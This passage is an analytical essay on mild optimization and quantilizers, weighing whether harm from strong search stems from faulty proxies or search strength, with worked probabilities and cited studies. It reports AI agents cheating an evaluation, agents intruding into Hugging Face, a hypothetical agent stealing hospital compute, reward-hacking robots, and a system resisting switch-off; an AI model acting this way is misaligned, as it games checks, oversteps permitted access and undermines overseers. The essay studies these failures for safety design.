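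In an open environment, a search chooses among courses of action, and its specification usually covers only some of their effects. Suppose an agent with internet access stole computing time from a hospital and used it to prove one of Erdős's conjectures. Comparator would correctly accept the proof, because it would be valid. An exact checker for the result is therefore not an accurate objective for an agent whose actions have other effects. In the Erdős test, isolation made up for the checker not covering those effects.

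| Case | Extent of the search | Check | What the systems could affect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős test | Up to 72 hours per conjecture | Exact for the formal statement | Their own isolated workspace | Two of 68 settled |
| METR's evaluation | Software tasks of varying length | Open to cheating | The test environment | A score that METR couldn't rely on |
| ExploitGym | About 1,200 agents over several days | Open to cheating, with harm to outsiders left out | Other companies' systems | Intrusion into Hugging Face |

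The mathematical successes and the intrusion differ in the strength of the search, the agents' freedom to act and the quality of the objective, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the harm. On the proxy view, a better objective would have prevented it, and on the strength view, a weaker search would have. Both views fit what happened. An experiment could distinguish between them by running the same agents on a mock network with sound and faulty objectives, while varying how long they search and what they can reach. Khattar and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving a simulated robot accurate and inaccurate predictions, but the robot had no way to break into other systems.

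The public record is also selective. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Reports of safety incidents are probably biased toward failures, since a search that exploits a faulty check without harming anyone rarely makes the news. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harmless case that did become public. Without a count of the other harmless cases, the public record can't show how often strong search with a faulty check causes serious harm.

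## How each view changes the argument against mild optimization

According to the argument against mild optimization, a quantilizer strong enough to produce a transformative plan has no protection against producing a harmful one. But the argument shows only that the bound on expected harm no longer gives useful protection at that strength. To show that such a quantilizer is dangerous, the critic also needs a claim about how the proxy ranks harmful plans.

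### The missing premise

Let $h$ be the base probability of a harmful plan, and let $s$ be the share of harmful plans, weighted by base probability, that land in the top fraction $q$. Harmful plans then take up $hs$ of that fraction. The quantilizer spreads all of its choices over the fraction in proportion to base probability, so

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{top }q)=\frac{h\,s}{q}.$$

The cost bound is the same expression with $s=1$, so the risk approaches the bound only when nearly all harmful plans are in the top fraction. In Gans's three-output example with $q=0.1$, $s=1$ under the faulty proxy, which ranks output C first, and $s=0$ under the exact proxy, which ranks it last.

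When $q$ is smaller than $h$, the top fraction is too small to hold all the harmful plans. With $h=10^{-9}$ and $q=10^{-12}$, it has room for only one in a thousand of them, and harm is certain if it holds that many. To argue for a 10% risk, the critic therefore has to claim only that one in 10,000 harmful plans ranks in the top fraction, not that most do.

Harmful plans make up a billionth of the base distribution, so for 10% of the top fraction to be harmful, they would have to be 100 million times as common there as they are overall. The argument needs the premise that the proxy favours harmful plans this strongly, but doesn't state it.

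### Where harmful plans land in the ranking

The table shows what happens to the risk under three possible rankings, with $h=10^{-9}$ throughout.

| How the proxy ranks harmful plans | Risk at $q=10^{-8}$ | Risk at $q=10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | 100% |
| Without regard to harm | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| Near the bottom, because the objective is accurate | About 0 | About 0 |

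If the score is unrelated to harm, then $s=q$, which cancels the $q$ in the denominator and leaves the base rate. Independent, heavy-tailed errors tend to have this effect under extreme selection. The search is then wasted, but the system is no more dangerous than the people it imitates.

A proxy can also favour harmful plans only slightly, and strong selection then magnifies that preference. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Unethical Optimization Principle* that an AI that maximizes risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, even if few available strategies are unethical, unless its objective allows enough for the risk of doing so.

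Suppose that 1% of strategies are unethical, that returns are normally distributed, and that cheating adds one standard deviation to the return. Unethical strategies then make up 15% of the strategies that return more than three standard deviations above the honest average (the top 0.16%), 53% of those above five, and 89% of those above seven. If the objective subtracts two standard deviations from every unethical strategy, their share above three standard deviations falls from 15% to about 0.02%. This requires an objective that can distinguish unethical strategies from honest ones.

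On the strength view, strong selection makes harm likely whatever the objective. On the proxy view, strong selection also makes harm likely if the proxy badly overrates harmful plans, but it causes almost no harm if the objective is accurate. So a terrible result from a strong search with an ordinary, imperfect score doesn't show which view is right.

Errors of the dangerous kind are likely because transformative and harmful plans are both likely to be powerful and have large effects, and a score that rewards large effects will rank both higher. In the original argument, harmful plans are a thousand times as common as transformative ones. If the score can't distinguish between them, 99.9% of the powerful plans at the top will be harmful. To keep the risk at 1% when $q=10^{-12}$, the score has to keep all but one in 100,000 harmful plans out of the top fraction. Ordinary outputs are a poor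 test of this ability because they include almost no powerful plans of either kind.

### If the danger comes from strength

If the objective is accurate, the clearest remaining danger from strong search is that running candidates to score them can cause harm. A quantilizer that draws about $1/q$ candidates draws about $h/q$ harmful ones on average. At $q=10^{-12}$, that is a thousand harmful candidates, which equals the bound that seemed too large to guarantee anything.

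If the system has to test every candidate plan in the real world, the critic of mild optimization is right. Making a transformative plan ten times as likely takes ten times as many trials, which causes ten times as much harm, whatever the objective.

Developers could still contain the trials, or find a base distribution in which good plans are more common. If a millionth of its outputs were transformative plans, about 20 bits of selection would be enough instead of 40. But the harm rate of $10^{-9}$ came from ordinary behaviour, and a much more capable source might produce harmful plans more often, so developers would have to estimate its rate separately.

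Whether a quantilizer is mild in any useful sense depends heavily on its base distribution. If the base distribution consists of all plans that computer programs can describe, with shorter programs more likely, a quantilizer at 40 bits does about as well as a maximizer that can consider any plan with a description of about 40 bits. One critic considered quantilizers a failure because of this equivalence. The objection seems fair for quantilizing over arbitrary programs, but it is much weaker when the base distribution is human behaviour that people have reason to trust.

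The arguments about resources and siren worlds both depend on an objective that misjudges plans. They therefore don't support the broader strength view, held by some people, that deep search is dangerous even if the system only ranks candidates and the objective is accurate. If that view were right, better objectives would not make strong systems safer, and people would have to choose between useful systems and safe ones.

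### When to maximize, quantilize or imitate

On the proxy view, how far a system should search depends on what its designers know about the proxy's errors. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees of maximizing the proxy, quantilizing, and imitating the base distribution. Carey assumes that the hidden part, which is whatever the proxy leaves out of the true value, averages at least $-k$ on the base distribution. The best strategy then depends on the range of values the hidden part can take.

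Each entry in the example table below is the lowest expected true value consistent with the following assumptions. The proxy score averages 0.5 on the base distribution and 0.8 in its top tenth, and the best option scores 1 but may be extremely rare. The average hidden loss is at most 0.01, except in the last row, where it is zero.

| Hidden part of true value | Maximize | Quantilize, q = 0.1 | Imitate |
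|---|---|---|---|
| Can only subtract, without limit | No guarantee | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Subtracts at most 0.3, may add any amount | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Subtracts at most 0.6, may add any amount | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| May add or subtract any amount | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.49 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Quantilizing has the best guarantee only when the hidden part can't add much value. Then an option with a huge hidden loss has to be rare, or it would raise the average loss above $k$. If large hidden gains are also possible, a gain on one option can offset a loss on another in the average. For example, two equally likely options with hidden values of $+1{,}000$ and $-1{,}000$ average to zero. Imitation picks each of them half the time, but a 0.5-quantilizer might always pick the one with the loss.

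If the hidden part can only subtract and averages zero, full optimization is safe among the options the base distribution can produce. The guarantee doesn't cover other options.

Carey's condition also requires the average hidden loss to be exactly zero. An average of one in a million still allows an expected loss of up to a million at $q=10^{-12}$. Designers are unlikely ever to know that the average is exactly zero, so the condition is more useful as a limiting case than as something to test for.

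MIRI describes a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. This roughly fits the case where quantilizing is best, because the score includes the profit but omits the harm of a crash. In an open-ended task, though, actions may have enormous hidden benefits as well as enormous hidden harms. Only imitation has a guarantee then, so quantilizing is a less general safeguard than it first appears.

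Carey also tested the strategies in three simulated games with faulty scores. For example, the score for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximize that score leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. One with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only one of the three in which the quantilizer had a guarantee. The quantilizers had only 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per game to learn from, with at most 38 in the top 1%, so they could only approximate the distribution that the theory describes.

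### Errors chosen by an adversary

Taylor gave another reason to quantilize. Suppose the designers know only that the average size of the proxy's error on the base distribution is at most $k$, and an adversary who knows how the system will choose decides where the errors go. The adversary does the most damage by overrating the options whose probability the system has raised the most. If the system multiplies no option's probability by more than $1/q$, it can lose at most $k/q$. The best defence is a quantilizer, unless no quantilizer can guarantee a positive true value, in which case the system should do nothing.

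This also determines the best $q$. Narrowing the top fraction raises the average score but also raises the possible loss, $k/q$. The guaranteed value is highest when it equals the lowest score in the top fraction. If scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the results are:

| Average proxy error, $k$ | Best $q$ | Selection strength | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.16 | 2.7 bits | 1 |
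| 0.0085 | 0.023 | 5.5 bits | 2 |
| 0.00038 | 0.0013 | 9.5 bits | 3 |
| 0.0000071 | 0.000032 | 15 bits | 4 |

The right limit on selection rises with the proxy's accuracy, but each further step of selection requires a much larger improvement in accuracy. For 40 bits of selection, the average error would have to be about $10^{-13}$.

An adversary is a very pessimistic model of error. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the average error size was 0.8. Under Taylor's rule the system would do nothing, yet the top millionth of options had an average true value of 3.5. The pessimism becomes more reasonable as selection gets stronger, because a search for high scores favors overrated options even without an adversary. But if designers have good evidence that errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, they can safely search much further than this rule allows.

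### A limit that rises with accuracy

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea into a proposal for setting the limit. His system learns a probability distribution over how much each policy might be worth to people, rather than a single score. The rule works as follows:

1. Developers test the system's estimates on ordinary policies that they kept out of its training, and calculate an upper limit on the average error.
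2. If the system makes no policy more than $1/q$ times likelier, the average error on the policies it chooses can be at most about $1/q$ times that limit.
3. The system considers every possible assignment of true values that is consistent with the larger error.
4. It chooses its policies so that expected true value is as high as possible under the worst of those assignments.

When the tests show that the estimates are reliable, fewer assignments remain possible and the system can select harder. The result is often an ordinary quantilizer. Sometimes the system also excludes the policies with the highest estimates, because those estimates are too noisy to trust.

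Mild optimization is then a stopgap, and the limit on optimization should rise as the objective improves. This reading is much more hopeful than the strength view, but it doesn't make 40 bits of selection safe today. Theoretical upper limits on a neural network's error are often well above the true error. Gillen cites a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven limit of about 16% and an estimated true error of 1.8%. Tests on held-out examples usually give tighter limits, but they can easily miss errors on very rare options.

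*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a rough idea of how much data stronger selection requires. In its model, a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the system may depart from the base distribution by at most $K$ nats of KL divergence, and true values have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over the base distribution is at most

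$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, so each doubling of the data supports about one more bit of selection. Even if every response were relevant, 300,000 comparisons would support about 19 bits, and 40 bits would take about 550 billion.

The paper's experiments used proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model as the true value. The largest gain from best-of-n grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. The theorem treats each response's true value as independent of the others, so a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. Real proxies generalize, and those that generalize well could support 40 bits with far less data.

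One commenter objected that Gillen's proposal limits the damage from proxy errors without removing it, which Gillen accepted. The commenter also thought developers would always be tempted to let a system optimize slightly more, since each increase would seem harmless until one crossed a threshold. Gillen replied that a limit derived from a measurement is less tempting to change than one picked by hand. That may be true, but a developer in a hurry could also choose an estimate of the error that allows more optimization.

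Another commenter pointed out that almost any way of keeping a system close to its base distribution is the best response to some adversary. A proof that a rule is optimal is therefore useful only if the adversary it assumes resembles the errors in real proxies. Gillen replied that his adversary represents the right problem, because it keeps the system from favouring overrated policies and because developers can measure the limit on its errors.

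The proposal also has trouble with long plans, because a sequence of individually likely actions can be extremely unlikely as a whole. Gillen suggests choosing each action in light of the earlier ones, so that complete plans have the intended probabilities. A commenter doubted that developers could often divide a plan this way without approximating, and approximations could bring back the problem.

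Gillen acknowledges that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes. Limits on the first system's choices would then not apply to the second. This is one of the better points for the strength view, although a successor with an accurate objective would not be dangerous merely because it maximized. Gillen tentatively proposes penalizing plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer would normally have.

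### Does mildness matter only for a proxy that can't use it?

One can argue from the proxy view that mild optimization is never worth having. Limiting the search is unnecessary if the objective is accurate and useless if it is inaccurate, since a mild system would still pursue the wrong thing.

Some proxies fit the second half of this dilemma, such as Wahi's score that overrates a common, worthless output. Wahi also restricted the system to a limited family of adjustments. With the score that overrated only rare outputs, the true value ended at a respectable 0.60. With the score that overrated the common output, a small adjustment lowered the true value to about 0.04.

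A modest target doesn't resolve a conflict of goals either. A system with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still try to get rid of the people who could switch it off.

But many proxies are accurate enough for only a limited amount of selection. That amount can even be enough to find transformative plans. Suppose, as before, that transformative plans have a combined base probability of $10^{-12}$, and that the proxy ranks them above all other plans except some harmful ones, which it wrongly puts at the very top.

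| Base probability of the overrated harmful plans | Maximizer | Quantilizer, $q=10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transformative plan | Transformative plan |
| $10^{-14}$ | Harmful plan | Transformative 99% of the time, harmful 1% |
| $10^{-12}$ | Harmful plan | Harmful plan |

The dilemma covers the top and bottom rows, but in the middle row the quantilizer nearly always succeeds while the maximizer always does harm. This quantilizer applies 40 bits of selection, so it is mild only compared with a maximizer, but whether a limit is worth having depends on that comparison.

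In the bottom row, raising $q$ doesn't improve the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. At $q=10^{-11}$, the quantilizer returns a harmful plan 10% of the time and a transformative plan 10% of the time. The ratio stays the same for any larger $q$, because the top fraction already contains all the plans of both kinds. A quantilizer can therefore be both transformative and reasonably safe only if overrated harmful plans are much rarer than transformative ones. Whether they are depends on the proxy, and adjusting $q$ can't change it.

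Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why a score can be sound at one strength and harmful at another. They rank a model's possible answers to a prompt by score and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at rank $u$, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ shifts towards the top ranks. More draws can reduce the true value only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and where it falls determines how many draws it takes for the damage to appear. If a score is faulty only in its top millionth, a search with a thousand draws reaches the faulty part about 0.1% of the time, while a search with ten million draws almost always reaches it.

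In one test, Gui and colleagues took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had a reward model score them in two ways. When the model scored each answer together with its question, accuracy peaked at 64 draws, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at four draws and was about six percentage points lower by 256. The answers and the reward model were the same in both cases, so the safe amount of selection depended on whether the model was given the question.

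They also propose a way to find the limit in practice. Developers check some answers to see whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than average, choose a cap on $n$ if they are, and test that cap on other answers. In public data on several kinds of task, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. But that data had only 32 answers per prompt, or about five bits of selection. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can show that a score stays sound when $n$ is larger than the set.

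This also weakens the first half of the dilemma. Limiting the search is unnecessary if the objective is accurate on everything the search could reach, but designers would have to know that it is this accurate. Good average accuracy isn't enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens (2025)* bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result, and the bound grows with the reward model's largest error.

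A designer who is fairly confident in an objective may therefore still want a limit. If there is a 90% chance that the proxy overrates no harmful plans and a 10% chance that it overrates some with a combined base probability of $10^{-14}$, a maximizer has a 10% chance of doing grave harm. A quantilizer with $q=10^{-12}$ reduces that chance to 0.1% and still returns a transformative plan 99.9% of the time.
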